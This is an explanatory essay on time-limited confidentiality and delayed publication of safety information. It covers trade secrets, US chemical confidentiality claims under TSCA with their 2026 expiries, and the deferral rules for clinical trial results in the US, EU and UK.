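# Time-limited confidentiality and delayed publication of safety findings

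## Why confidentiality might carry an end date

Time-limited confidentiality lets an organisation keep information secret for a period, after which it must either release the information or justify keeping it secret longer. Versions exist in several fields where outsiders have a stake in what the organisation knows. Chemical manufacturers claim confidentiality for some of what they tell regulators about their products. Sponsors of clinical trials can delay posting results. Security researchers withhold the details of a software flaw while the vendor fixes it, and central banks publish the records of their meetings weeks or years later.

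Developers of frontier AI models (those among the most capable and compute-intensive of their time) now hold similar information. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, and they keep records of incidents. Some of this material has commercial value, and some could help an attacker. Outsiders would also need it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Setting a release date is a middle course between publishing everything immediately and publishing nothing. How well this works depends a good deal on the reason for the secrecy.

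### Trade secrets and confidential business information

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, from formulas and prototypes to procedures and code. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that protection needs no registration and has no time limit. It lasts until someone lawfully discovers the information and makes it public, or the holder lets it become public. The Coca-Cola formula is a familiar example. A patent, by contrast, gives the inventor a right to exclude others, generally for no more than 20 years, in return for publishing a description of the invention.

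A trade secret has no fixed term, but its owner can still lose it. Although the law forbids espionage and breach of contract, a competitor may buy the product, take it apart and use whatever it learns. It may also develop the same idea independently and even patent it. In practice, a trade secret therefore lasts for a period that nobody knows in advance and no public authority sets.

Confidential business information (CBI) is information that a company gives a regulator and asks it to withhold from the public for commercial reasons. In the United States, companies usually base such requests on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. The exemption covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "confidential", a word whose legal meaning changed in 2019. For more than forty years before that, courts had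 followed a test from a 1974 case, as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts. Information counted as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* was a later dispute over how much each shop in the food-stamp programme took in benefits every year. The trial court found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the figures released. The Supreme Court rejected the harm test. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

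Competitive harm usually fades with time, so under the old test a requester could argue that ten-year-old figures no longer hurt anybody. But an owner's habit of keeping information private need not change. A company that has kept a file private for thirty years still meets that condition, so some other rule is needed to end this kind of secrecy.

### Three reasons for withholding, and how they age

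The most obvious reason for confidentiality is commercial, since a firm that has paid to learn something about its product does not want rivals to get that knowledge for free. This reason usually weakens over time as rivals catch up and firms replace their products, though the pace varies. WIPO notes that competitors are more likely to reverse engineer a product than a manufacturing process, so process secrets tend to last longer. The same is probably true of safety testing. Test results for a product that a company has withdrawn from sale are of little use to a rival, but the testing method may stay valuable for as long as the company uses it.

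Publication can also help people who mean harm. A description of how to defeat a lock is useful to burglars until the owner changes the lock. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) describes a parallel problem in intelligence gathering. States hide their sources and methods because an adversary who learns of them can take countermeasures. A government that discovers someone has broken its code, for example, will change the code. Satellite photography is harder to counter, since large troop movements must eventually happen in the open. Hiding a method is of no use once the adversary already knows about it. The danger from attackers therefore depends mainly on whether the weakness still exists and who else knows of it, and little on how much time has passed. It can disappear on the day a vendor ships a repair, but it may not fade at all where no repair is possible, as with a recipe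 for a weapon made from ordinary materials.

Time only partly weakens the case for protecting candour. People report mistakes more freely when they don't expect publicity, and a version of this concern appears in the 1974 test, which considered the government's future supply of information. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) describes the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes of March 2003, when ministers discussed military action in Iraq. In 2012, nine years after the meetings, the Attorney General argued that ministers must be able to challenge one another in private. Such a refusal protects future conversations more than old ones, because ministers who see past minutes published will draw conclusions about their own. Embarrassment fades, careers end, and an editor can remove names, but people still adjust what they say to what they expect to happen to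 it. A release date that everyone knows in advance should do less damage than an unexpected release.

Scholars disagree about how much secrecy encourages candour. Mokrosinska cites studies of the European Union's Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament to support the view that closed settings encourage frank exchange and make compromise easier. Abazi (2015), in *Secrecy and oversight in the European Union*, points to research suggesting that secret decisions go wrong because public debate never corrects their errors and biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) observes that openness can leave less to release, because civil servants who know the public can request their papers may talk instead of writing. These findings concern politicians and officials, so they apply only loosely to an engineer deciding whether to report a near miss, whose position is rather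 different.

One document can involve all of these interests. An incident report might contain a design detail, a description of an attack detailed enough to repeat, and the name of the employee who made the error. A single release date for the whole report will be too late for some of this information and too early for the rest.

### Kinds of clock

The simplest time limit is a fixed expiry, where confidentiality ends on a known date whether or not the holder agrees. For example, patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing. A fixed date lets everyone plan ahead, but it applies equally to trivial and serious secrets.

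A renewable expiry, or sunset, ends a confidentiality claim unless the holder renews it, usually with a substantiation, the written reasons for keeping the information confidential. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) works this way. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*, many claims last ten years unless the company reasserts and substantiates them in time. The advantage is that a claim lapses if the company forgets about it or no longer cares, whereas an open-ended claim would keep the information hidden for good. But a company that can renew without limit can still keep its secret forever, which is the argument for an outer limit, a final date that the company cannot extend for any reason.

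Other confidentiality periods last until an event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in public purchasing, an authority may disclose competitors' bids only after its final decision. Abazi describes police concealing the time and place of an arrest until they have made it. Deferring trial results until a drug wins market approval is another example. This kind of limit can match the reason for secrecy closely, because the event may also remove that reason. But the event may never happen, as when a company shelves a product before approval, or the holder of the information may decide when it happens.

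In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. The confidential period starts when this outsider notifies the vendor, who then has until the deadline to fix the flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the details are far less dangerous when published than they were at the time of notice.

### Release to whom

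Information can remain confidential even when several people read it. In a 1993 case about FBI informants, which the Department of Justice guidance discusses, the Supreme Court accepted that a person may speak in confidence knowing that a limited group will hear. A trade secret likewise remains one when its holder shares it under a confidentiality agreement. So a regulator or an auditor (an outside examiner who checks a company's claims) can read the full file during the secret period.

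Nobody can undo a public release, but an official who has withheld a file for too long can still release it. That difference alone will incline a cautious official towards delay.

Abazi's study of EU institutions helps distinguish what oversight bodies need to know from what citizens need to know. To hold someone to account, an oversight body needs details of who did what, when and how. Citizens can make do with less, provided they know that there is a legitimate ground for withholding information and learn the outcome of the oversight. This works only if the overseers can get the information without relying on the goodwill of whoever keeps it secret. A regulator with the power to demand documents can do this, but even an able auditor cannot if the company chooses what the auditor sees.

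An end date is hard to enforce when outsiders don't know that a secret exists, because nobody can complain that a document failed to appear if nobody had heard of it. Abazi distinguishes a shallow secret, where outsiders know that someone is withholding something, from a deep one, where they don't know and so can't act. A minimal record, a short public entry that discloses the existence of a study, finding or incident but not its details, turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Even that entry can sometimes reveal too much. American agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a requested document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Similarly, a public note that a named product has an unrepaired flaw could tell attackers where to look.

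### Thompson's argument for temporary secrecy

The general case for temporary secrecy owes much to the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens of a democracy must be able to judge what officials do in their name, so they need to know what officials do. Yet some policies would work badly, or not at all, if they were public. Mokrosinska's examples include a currency devaluation and the placing of undercover police. A society could give up such policies or give up accountability for them. According to Chinen, Thompson looked for ways to keep some of both, such as keeping a policy secret for a time and then opening it to public evaluation.

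Thompson did not think later review was enough, because temporary secrecy still weakens accountability and consent while it lasts. He therefore also required what he called second-order publicity, meaning that the decision to keep something secret should itself be open to debate. He held that a secret is justified only if it promotes democratic discussion of the merits of a policy and citizens and their representatives can deliberate about whether it does. Unlike a company that picks its own delay, a legislature goes some way towards meeting that standard when it debates in public how long companies may withhold test data and then writes the period into law.

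Mokrosinska objects to the common inference that a secret is legitimate because it is necessary. Secrecy excludes citizens from a decision even when it is necessary, and necessity cannot restore the authority the government loses by excluding them. Legitimacy could still come from another source, and a rule that a legislature openly adopted in advance is a plausible one.

Thompson was writing about governments. A private company does not owe the public an account of everything it does, so the argument applies to it mainly through the state. When a regulator leaves a product on the market based on tests no one else has seen, citizens cannot judge the regulator's decision either. Where no regulator makes such a decision, the case for disclosure has to rest more directly on the risk the company creates for other people.

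### What later release cannot do

In Chinen's summary, Thompson saw that his solution, second-order publicity, does not help when the disputed element is specific to the case, revealing it would undermine the policy, and the effects are irreversible. Chinen's discussion of the Iraq war illustrates this. The American government argued for the invasion partly from classified information, the invasion cut the debate short, and the two main claims, about weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists, proved untrue. Citizens could then judge the decision but not reverse it. Chinen adds that information may be declassified decades after it could have helped hold anyone responsible.

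Retrospective accountability means judging a decision after the fact, once the information behind it has come out. Prospective accountability means the decision-maker has to justify the choice beforehand, while the people it affects can still object. Abazi makes a similar distinction: disclosure after the event can be enough to hold officials to account, but public deliberation needs the information before the choice. Delayed publication supports retrospective accountability. It may also influence decisions earlier, since a manager who expects the file to open in five years has a reason to take care now, though that reason is weak if the manager expects to have left by then.

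People also use safety information to protect themselves, and delay defeats that purpose. A worker who handles a solvent needs to know about its hazards while handling it, and a patient needs to know a drug's side effects before taking it. A report published ten years later may tell them who was to blame, but it comes too late to protect them. I think this is the most serious objection to end dates for safety findings, and it suggests splitting the information. The warning and the protective step would be released immediately, while the formula, the attack method or the internal correspondence would stay confidential until the end date. American chemicals law already makes a similar division by naming several categories of information that companies may not protect as confidential business information.

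Much then turns on the details of a scheme, and four questions bring most of them out.

- Who holds the information meanwhile? If only the company has it, nobody outside can check that the file is complete, or that it still exists when the date comes.
- What starts the clock? It might be the creation of the record, its submission to a regulator, an approval or a private notice, and a holder who controls the start can put off the end.
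- Who can extend it, and on what showing? Chinen warns that a society may keep deferring disclosure in the hope of a better-informed decision later, and go on doing so indefinitely.
- What happens when it runs out? Publication may be automatic, or the public may gain no more than the right to ask, and a holder who stays silent may or may not face a penalty.

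## The ten-year limit on chemical confidentiality claims

Since 2016, US law has set a renewable ten-year limit on chemical manufacturers' confidentiality claims, and the first claims reached it on 22 June 2026. The limit is in section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which governs what the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may publish from the information companies send it about industrial chemicals.

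### From open-ended claims to a ten-year term

Before 2016, confidentiality claims had no end date. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group that has repeatedly sued EPA over chemical secrecy, says claims received little scrutiny. By EDF's count in 2017, companies had hidden the identities of more than 17,000 of the roughly 85,000 chemicals on the TSCA Inventory, EPA's register of chemicals in commerce. According to a report that EDF summarised, about 70% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals between 1979 and 1982 claimed the chemical's identity as confidential, and the share had reached 92% by 1990. EDF says this happened because companies learned that unjustified claims had few or no consequences.

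The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which became law on 22 June 2016, rewrote section 14 and introduced the ten-year term. A company must now give reasons for most confidentiality claims when it files the information, and EPA must review many of these claims.

The ten-year limit largely excludes older claims. Under the U.S. Code, EPA generally cannot require a justification for keeping information confidential if it received the information before 22 June 2016, but the exceptions are broad. EPA may reopen an older claim if, for example, it has given the chemical high priority for a risk evaluation. It must reopen one when someone requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act, when it has good grounds to doubt the claim, or when it finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If EPA upholds the claim, the information is protected for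 ten years from the date of that decision.

Congress also told EPA to check the identity claims for every confidential chemical still in use. That work has already made more names public than many people expected the expiry dates to. EPA's *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory* lists 377 identities that the agency made public in October 2021, 579 in August 2023 and 1,109 in May 2024. EPA released the first 377 because at least one manufacturer had reported each chemical without asking for secrecy, and the agency reasoned that the chemical's presence in American commerce was therefore not secret.

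### What a company has to show

A company making a claim under the amended section must state that it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information private and that no other federal law requires its release. It must also state that it has a reasonable basis for concluding that disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position, and for believing that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. A company official certifies that these statements are true.

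The statement about competitive harm preserves, for chemicals, the test that the Supreme Court removed from the Freedom of Information Act in 2019. A company that wants another ten years of confidentiality therefore has to argue that disclosure would still harm its competitive position.

EPA's first rules for the Inventory review did not ask companies about the reverse-engineering test. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that this omission was arbitrary. According to EDF's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Public’s Right to Know about Chemicals in Use*, the court reasoned that EPA had in effect deleted a criterion that Congress wrote into the law.

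EPA has 90 days to review a new claim. It must review every claim for the identity of a chemical already on sale, but only a representative quarter of the other claims that require justification, which it selects by taking every fourth submission. Many of the rest probably go through their first ten years without anyone checking the justification. EPA staff must review every extension request, however, according to the agency's May 2026 webinar slides, *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests*, so many claims will get their first real examination in the tenth year.

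### How a claim expires

EPA must notify the company at least 60 days before a confidentiality claim expires. The company must request and substantiate any extension at least 30 days before the expiry date, so it may have as little as 30 days to respond. EPA must then decide by the expiry date. Each extension can last up to ten years, and the statute does not limit the number of extensions.

A company seeking to extend a claim doesn't always have to write new reasons. For information other than a chemical's identity, EPA lets it rely on its original substantiation. For any information, including chemical identity, the company may cite a substantiation from another submission. EPA advises companies that write new answers to explain why they need another ten years. A reviewer who receives only the old reasons will have to judge whether an argument from 2016 still holds in 2026, perhaps with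 little evidence about how the market has changed.

The outcome when somebody misses a step depends on who missed it.

| What happens | Effect on the information |
|---|---|
| EPA notifies the company late | It stays confidential until EPA has met the notice requirement |
| EPA has not decided on a timely request by the expiry date | It stays confidential until EPA finishes the review |
| The company receives proper notice but files no timely request | Protection ends, and EPA may publish without warning the company again |
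| EPA refuses the extension | EPA must give written reasons and wait 30 days; if the company sues in time, release waits for the court's ruling |

Delay by the agency therefore favours secrecy. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), the official notice that set out the procedure in January, bases this on a provision under which EPA's failure to act does not end a claim. The provision protects companies from losing a secret through somebody else's mistake, but it also lets an overstretched agency prolong secrecy by falling behind. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, found EPA slipping further behind its statutory deadlines, and the agency's budget request for 2027 would cut about 61 full-time posts from its TSCA work.

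If the company says nothing, its claim expires and EPA may release the information, but section 14 sets no general date by which it must do so. The disclosure requirement is slightly stronger for chemical identities. After a claim expires, EPA must, as far as is practicable, link the chemical's real name to the code it used for the chemical in public documents.

Protection can end early. If EPA bans a chemical or phases it out, the law presumes that information about it is no longer confidential, with exceptions for uses that remain legal and for some exports. The manufacturer has 30 days from EPA's notice to ask for continued secrecy or a delay, and must overcome a presumption that the public interest in disclosure outweighs its own interest in secrecy. EPA must also disclose confidential information when it decides disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable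 risk. It normally gives the company 15 days' warning, but none if the harm is imminent and substantial.

### One clock for each chemical identity

Several companies may make or import the same chemical and each claim its identity as confidential. Publishing the identity for one company reveals it for all of them, so EPA sets one expiry date per chemical, ten years after the filing date of the first claim that it approved under the amended law. Later claims from any company do not reset that date.

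Suppose company A tells EPA on 1 March 2018 that it has begun making a new chemical and claims the identity as confidential. EPA approves the claim. Company B starts importing the same chemical and files its own claim on 1 March 2025. Both claims expire on 1 March 2028, so company B gets three years of protection. EPA must give notice by 1 January 2028, and any extension request is due by 31 January. If EPA grants an extension, the identity can stay confidential until 1 March 2038. If nobody requests one, both companies lose protection when the claims expire. Company B would be unwise to rely on company A to make the request, because company A may have stopped making the chemical and no longer care whether its identity is public.

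The law firm Arnold & Porter warned clients about these shorter periods in its bulletin *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The shorter periods are better for the public, even if they seem hard on latecomers, because a steady supply of new entrants could otherwise keep a name hidden without anyone ever renewing a claim. The expiry date is also meant to be public, and the Inventory has a column for it, but EPA acknowledged on its *CBI Claim Expiration* page in May 2026 that the dates for some chemicals were still missing.

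A company can also fail to protect someone else's secret. An importer may know a chemical only by its accession number, a public code that stands in for the name. EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the rule that set out the current procedures, required such an importer to assert a confidentiality claim for an identity it did not know. Trade associations objected that if the importer failed to do so, the manufacturer's secret could be exposed. The D.C. Circuit (2024) heard their challenge together with one from EDF and held that part of the rule unlawful, according to Justia's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024). A manufacturer that knows the name and reports it openly can still end the secret for everyone, as the 377 chemicals of 2021 illustrate.

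### Information outside the ten-year limit

Section 14 exempts seven categories of information from routine substantiation and from expiry:

- specific details of how a company makes or processes a chemical, mixture or article;
- marketing and sales information;
- the identities of suppliers and customers;
- the full composition of a mixture and the percentage of each ingredient;
- specific details of how a chemical or mixture is used or functions in a process, mixture or article;
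- a company's specific production or import volumes;
- the specific identity of a new chemical before it first goes on sale, if the company claimed it as confidential in its notice to EPA.

Protection for these categories continues until the company withdraws the claim or EPA learns that the information doesn't qualify. The seventh category covers only the period before sale. EDF argued that companies should have to reassert and substantiate those early claims once the chemical reaches the market, but the court ruled in 2024 that the law does not require it. The ten-year period for a chemical's identity starts later, with the first approved claim in a filing that is not exempt, such as the notice that manufacture has begun.

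The list covers much of the information competitors would most want. Open-ended protection makes more sense for process details than for old sales figures and volumes, which probably lose their value faster than most chemical names do. Congress partly compensated by allowing EPA to publish combined production volumes and general descriptions of processes and uses.

If a company is unsure whether a detail is exempt, EPA advises it to request an extension. If it doesn't, and the information is not clearly in an exempt category, EPA will assume that the company has let the claim expire.

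### Health studies with the chemical's name removed

The rule for disclosing safety evidence does not depend on the ten-year limit. Confidentiality under section 14 does not prevent EPA from disclosing a health and safety study of a chemical that is on sale, subject to testing requirements, or subject to advance notice to EPA. If someone requests such a study under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency cannot withhold it as commercially confidential. The main exception is for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

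A public study can still be hard to use if nobody outside EPA knows which chemical it concerns. The company must supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as possible without revealing the confidential part. With only that name, a toxicologist may learn that a substance damages the liver in rats but be unable to find other studies of it, and a worker cannot tell whether a drum at work contains it.

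As a partial remedy, Congress requires EPA to give each confidential chemical a unique identifier, apply it to everything it publishes about that chemical, and publish an annual list of the identifiers with their expiry dates. Readers can then find all the studies of a chemical even when its name is withheld. EPA was late in setting this up. Denison, an EDF scientist, compared the agency's first list of 449 identifiers, released in December 2019, with its published notices of new manufacture in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*. Half of the 369 notices that gave only a generic name had no identifier.

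Denison also found that EPA had allowed companies to keep the chemical's name secret in at least 23 notices of substantial risk, which companies must file when they learn that a chemical may be dangerous. In 13 of these cases, the companies' filings indicated that the chemical was on sale, and Denison argued that EPA's regulations made the name part of the safety information. Another company submitted an eight-page safety data sheet, and the public version was a single blank page. Denison wrote as an advocate for a group in dispute with EPA, but the blank page is documented in the public record.

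EDF later argued in court that EPA's 2023 rule defined "health and safety study" too narrowly. The court rejected the challenge, finding the definition consistent with the statute. Anyone disputing what counts as part of a study will therefore have to start from EPA's wording.

Some people can learn a chemical's confidential name before the confidentiality claim expires. In an emergency, EPA must give the name to a doctor, nurse, poison control centre or first responder who reasonably suspects that they need it, and they can sign any required confidentiality agreement later. Outside an emergency, a doctor treating a patient must first explain the need in writing and sign an agreement. These exceptions help once somebody suspects exposure, but they don't help a worker who has no reason to see a doctor.

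### Approvals and denials

By 1 April 2025, EPA had made 10,693 final determinations on claims filed since the 2016 amendments, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved every reviewed claim in 6,483 cases (about 61%), denied every one in 3,042, and approved some claims and denied others in the remaining 1,168. These results differ greatly from those EDF criticised in early 2020, after EPA released its first 667 determinations. The denial rate had already risen sharply in the next table EPA published, which covers cases received up to June 2020.

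| Point in time | Determinations | Approved | Denied | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release, December 2019 | 667 | 91% | 2% | 6% |
| Cases received to 15 June 2020 | 1,581 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Cases received to 1 October 2024 | 10,229 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| Cases received to 1 April 2025 | 10,693 | 61% | 28% | 11% |

The rows are cumulative, so they understate the shift in EPA's decisions. If the first two rows are comparable, EPA denied roughly 590 of the 914 cases it decided between them, or almost two-thirds. Approvals then recovered. Between the last two rows, EPA added 464 determinations and approved only 150 of them in full, but that is a small batch, and EPA warns that it sometimes corrects earlier figures.

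EPA has not explained the rise. The agency began counting each chemical in a joint submission as a separate case only in August 2021, after the rise, so the change in counting cannot have caused it. The 2019 ruling on reverse engineering may have made reviewers stricter, though Denison saw no sign of this in the first batch of decisions. Or EPA may have cleared the easy approvals first.

Some denials are probably due to faulty paperwork. EPA's *Deficient TSCA CBI Submissions* describes a common mistake in which companies justify secrecy for the chemical's identity but give no reasons for the other information they mark as confidential. They get ten business days to correct such a claim, after which EPA may deny it. A denial for this reason doesn't show whether the information had commercial value. EPA's spreadsheet of decisions gives a short reason for each one, so an outsider could sort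 the denials by cause, but the early entries were too vague to help much. Denison found the same sentence of approval 608 times among them.

The agency also has a backlog of about 7,500 undecided cases. By April 2025 it had received 25,027 cases subject to review, and the backlog is what remains after subtracting the final determinations and 6,814 cases closed without one, mostly because the claims turned out to be exempt or to need no review. Six months earlier, EPA had put the backlog at 7,121 and attributed a recent increase largely to a periodic round of chemical reporting. EPA has 90 days for each review, but a backlog of this size suggests that many companies wait much longer, and their information stays confidential in the meantime.

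### The first expiries

The first claims to expire were those that companies made on 22 June 2016, the day the amendments became law. EPA posted lists of the submissions, chemicals and companies with claims expiring in June and July 2026, added lists for August on 29 May, and promised monthly updates. It held its training webinar on 6 May, 17 days before the deadline for requesting an extension of the earliest claims. *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, by the law firm Steptoe, reported that officials said they were "scrambling" to build the online system. It also reported that several thousand submissions would be affected by the end of 2027.

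Beveridge & Diamond confirmed in late June that claims had begun to expire. There appears to be no public count of how many companies requested extensions, how many EPA granted, or how much information it released. The agency's published statistics cover only its reviews of initial claims. Until it also reports on extensions, outsiders can't tell whether the ten-year limit is leading to disclosure or mainly to renewed claims.

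Companies complain about the work of keeping their claims and the risk of losing a secret by accident. A firm that filed dozens of reports on one chemical may have to track a separate date for each, so some in the industry want to combine claims by substance, according to Steptoe. Over ten years, the employee who made the filing may leave, the company may merge with another, or the password may be lost. EPA sends notice to the contact on file if that account still works, but a public list on the agency's website can also count as notice. The chemicals lawyer Bergeson (2026) warned in *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy* that companies will have to be "hypervigilant" to keep their claims.

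EPA has addressed part of this. An official other than the one who made the original filing may request the extension, and the agency publishes a list of company names as an additional alert. Any system that treats silence as consent will cause some companies to lose protection by accident, because the agency can't tell a company that missed the notice from one that no longer cares. A second notice to companies that haven't replied would be a cheap way to reduce the risk. The burden on companies is harder to judge without figures, but justifying a claim once in ten years doesn't seem excessive for information a company considers valuable, especially when it may reuse its old reasons.

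### The fight over 84 unredacted filings

Companies also face a more immediate threat to their secrets from *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, a lawsuit that began in March 2020, before the first confidentiality claims expired. Five groups allege that EPA publishes information about new chemicals late, fails to put it online, and withholds material that section 14 does not protect, including health and safety studies. The dispute concerns premanufacture notices, the long technical files that companies must send to EPA before they make a new chemical.

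In December 2025 the court ordered EPA to give the groups 84 of these notices unredacted, under a protective order that requires the groups to keep the contents confidential. EPA notified the companies concerned. Bloomberg Law's *Arkema Asks Court to Bar EPA From Releasing Its Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that one of them, the chemical manufacturer Arkema, received two of these notifications in February 2026. Arkema sued the following month, arguing that the order covers too much, protects the contents too weakly and goes beyond what section 14 allows.

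Bergeson shares these concerns and adds that EPA and the groups negotiated the protective order without the companies whose secrets were at stake. The order offers those companies no commercially satisfactory remedy if someone leaks a file by mistake. But it is hard to show that a redaction was unlawful without seeing what it covers. A judge could examine the originals privately, which would expose fewer secrets, but a court without specialist help would struggle to review 84 technical files of several hundred pages each.

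EPA missed the original deadline of 23 March 2026 and asked the court to suspend the order because of Arkema's suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others* (2026), the court moved the deadline to 22 May to give the parties time to settle Arkema's objections. The court later extended it again, to 24 July. In the latest account of the case, from mid-2026, Beveridge & Diamond expected another extension. The groups requested the public versions of these files before suing in 2020, so any ten-year claims in them will probably come up for renewal by early 2030.

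## Deferred publication of clinical trial results

The sponsor of a drug trial (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) must normally publish a summary of the results within about a year and needs a legal ground to take longer. American chemicals law starts from the opposite presumption, and a manufacturer's confidentiality claim keeps information hidden until the claim lapses. For trial results, the United States caps the usual delay at two years from the date the sponsor claims it. The European Union let sponsors defer some documents for up to seven years, then abolished deferral in June 2024. Britain extended the delay it allows to as much as ten years in April 2026.

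The stage of testing affects how much a delay matters. Phase 1 trials give a drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it. Phase 2 and 3 trials test whether it works in patients, and phase 4 trials study it after approval. Competitors can learn from an early trial what a company is working on years before there is anything to sell, while a late trial is more likely to affect how doctors treat people.

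### The American delay and its cap

American sponsors post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The regulation *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) requires results within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant is examined or treated for the trial's main outcome. Phase 1 drug trials are exempt.

The sponsor must report how many people started and finished in each arm (group receiving the same treatment), the data for each main and secondary outcome, every type of serious adverse event and all deaths. It may black out trade secrets in the protocol (the trial's plan), but the regulation has no such option for the results tables.

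A sponsor can postpone the deadline if the FDA had not approved the product for any use before the primary completion date. Before the results are due, the sponsor must certify that it intends to continue developing the product and is seeking approval or may do so later. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product for a use that the trial studied, or after the sponsor withdraws its application and does not resubmit it for at least 210 days, whichever comes first. If neither happens, the results are due two years after the certification. A similar delay exists for new uses of products already on the market.

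Suppose a trial of a new drug reaches primary completion on 1 March 2024, so its results are due on 1 March 2025. The sponsor files a certification on 1 February 2025.

| What happens next | Results due |
|---|---|
| The FDA approves the drug on 15 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| The sponsor withdraws its application on 1 September 2025 and never resubmits it | 29 April 2026 |
| The FDA refuses approval and the sponsor keeps trying | 1 February 2027 |
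| The sponsor has still not applied for approval | 1 February 2027 |

The cap runs from the certification, so a sponsor that certifies just before the deadline can get almost three years from primary completion, while one that certifies on the day of primary completion gets only two. The sponsor does not have to show that publication would harm it, so the delay is much easier to obtain than an extension under the Toxic Substances Control Act, though it is also much shorter.

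A sponsor can also request an extension for good cause, which may move the deadline past the two-year cap. It must apply before the results are due, explain why it cannot meet the deadline and estimate when it will submit them. It may apply more than once, and the regulation sets no maximum. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, notes that the government intended to grant such requests only in limited circumstances. A sponsor whose request is refused can appeal. If it does not, it must submit the results by the original deadline or within 30 days of the refusal, whichever is later.

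According to the National Library of Medicine, a sponsor need not post results if the trial reached primary completion before 18 January 2017 and the FDA had not approved the product by then. The exemption holds even if the FDA approved the product later, so results from some trials of medicines now in use will never be due.

### Why the European Union gave up deferral

When the EU's registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), opened in 2022, sponsors had to publish almost the whole application file for each trial, apart from personal data and commercially confidential information. They could protect these by redacting the documents or by deferring publication, in some cases for up to seven years after the trial ended. The maximum deferral depended on the type of trial and document.

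Deferral was meant to protect confidential passages, but it also saved sponsors the work of redacting them. The law firm Cooley reported in *EMA Adopts Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* that many sponsors deferred their documents and made few redactions. This combination was hard to manage because a sponsor that had redacted too little risked exposing a secret when the deferral ended. Other sponsors redacted too much. In *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals*, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that sponsors had blacked out full pages of some documents, and that there was concern that national authorities were doing little to challenge this. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how often sponsors abused either option.

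The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which maintains the registry, consulted on the rules in 2023 and removed deferral. EMA's *Revised transparency rules for the EU Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS)* gives the agency's reasons: patients would sooner get the information they had called most relevant to them, doctors would find the registry easier to use, and sponsors would have a simpler process.

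In exchange, the public lost access to many documents. EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) sets out the new timetable, which depends on the kind of trial rather than on a request from the sponsor.

| Information | Phase 1 and similar trials | Phase 2 to 4 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 30 months after the trial ends in the EU and associated countries | When the first national authority decides on the application |
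| Summary of results | 30 months after the trial ends | As soon as the sponsor submits it |
| Notices of serious breaches, urgent safety measures and unexpected events | 30 months after the trial ends, once the authorities have assessed them | Once the authorities have assessed them |
| Full clinical study report, where one exists | As soon as the sponsor submits it, which it must do within 30 days of marketing authorisation | The same |
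| Most other documents | Never | Never |

The registry no longer publishes some documents, including the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about the drug for the trial's doctors. Under the old system, researchers might have had to wait seven years for a redacted brochure. But the protocol for a phase 3 trial is published at the start of the trial, when patients can still use it to decide whether to take part. This is probably a good exchange for patients, but a worse one for researchers who want to reconstruct what a sponsor knew before it gave a drug to people.

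The delay for phase 1 safety notices is harder to defend. An urgent safety measure in one trial could matter to volunteers in another trial of a similar drug, and a notice could describe the danger without revealing much about the product. The registry shows immediately when a national authority suspends or revokes a trial, so outsiders may learn that something has gone wrong long before they learn what it was.

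The change also cancelled releases that the old rules had required. Documents in applications submitted before 18 June 2024 remain unpublished, whether or not the sponsor had deferred them, unless the sponsor later updates them through certain kinds of application. Someone waiting for a deferral to end in 2029 may therefore never see the file. Regulators can change the rules before a distant release date arrives, which makes the date less reliable.

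Full study reports have also been slow to arrive. The German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported in *Einblicke in Arzneimittelstudien* (May 2026) that the first ones had become public, more than four years after the registry opened.

### Britain's renewable deferrals

Under British rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, a sponsor normally has 12 months from the end of a trial to publish a summary of results. It can apply to the Health Research Authority (HRA), a public body with a legal duty to promote research transparency, to defer publication to as late as 30 months after the trial ends. The HRA will normally agree only if the deferral is necessary to protect commercially confidential information, meaning non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the sponsor's legitimate economic interest. It expects such requests only for early-phase trials.

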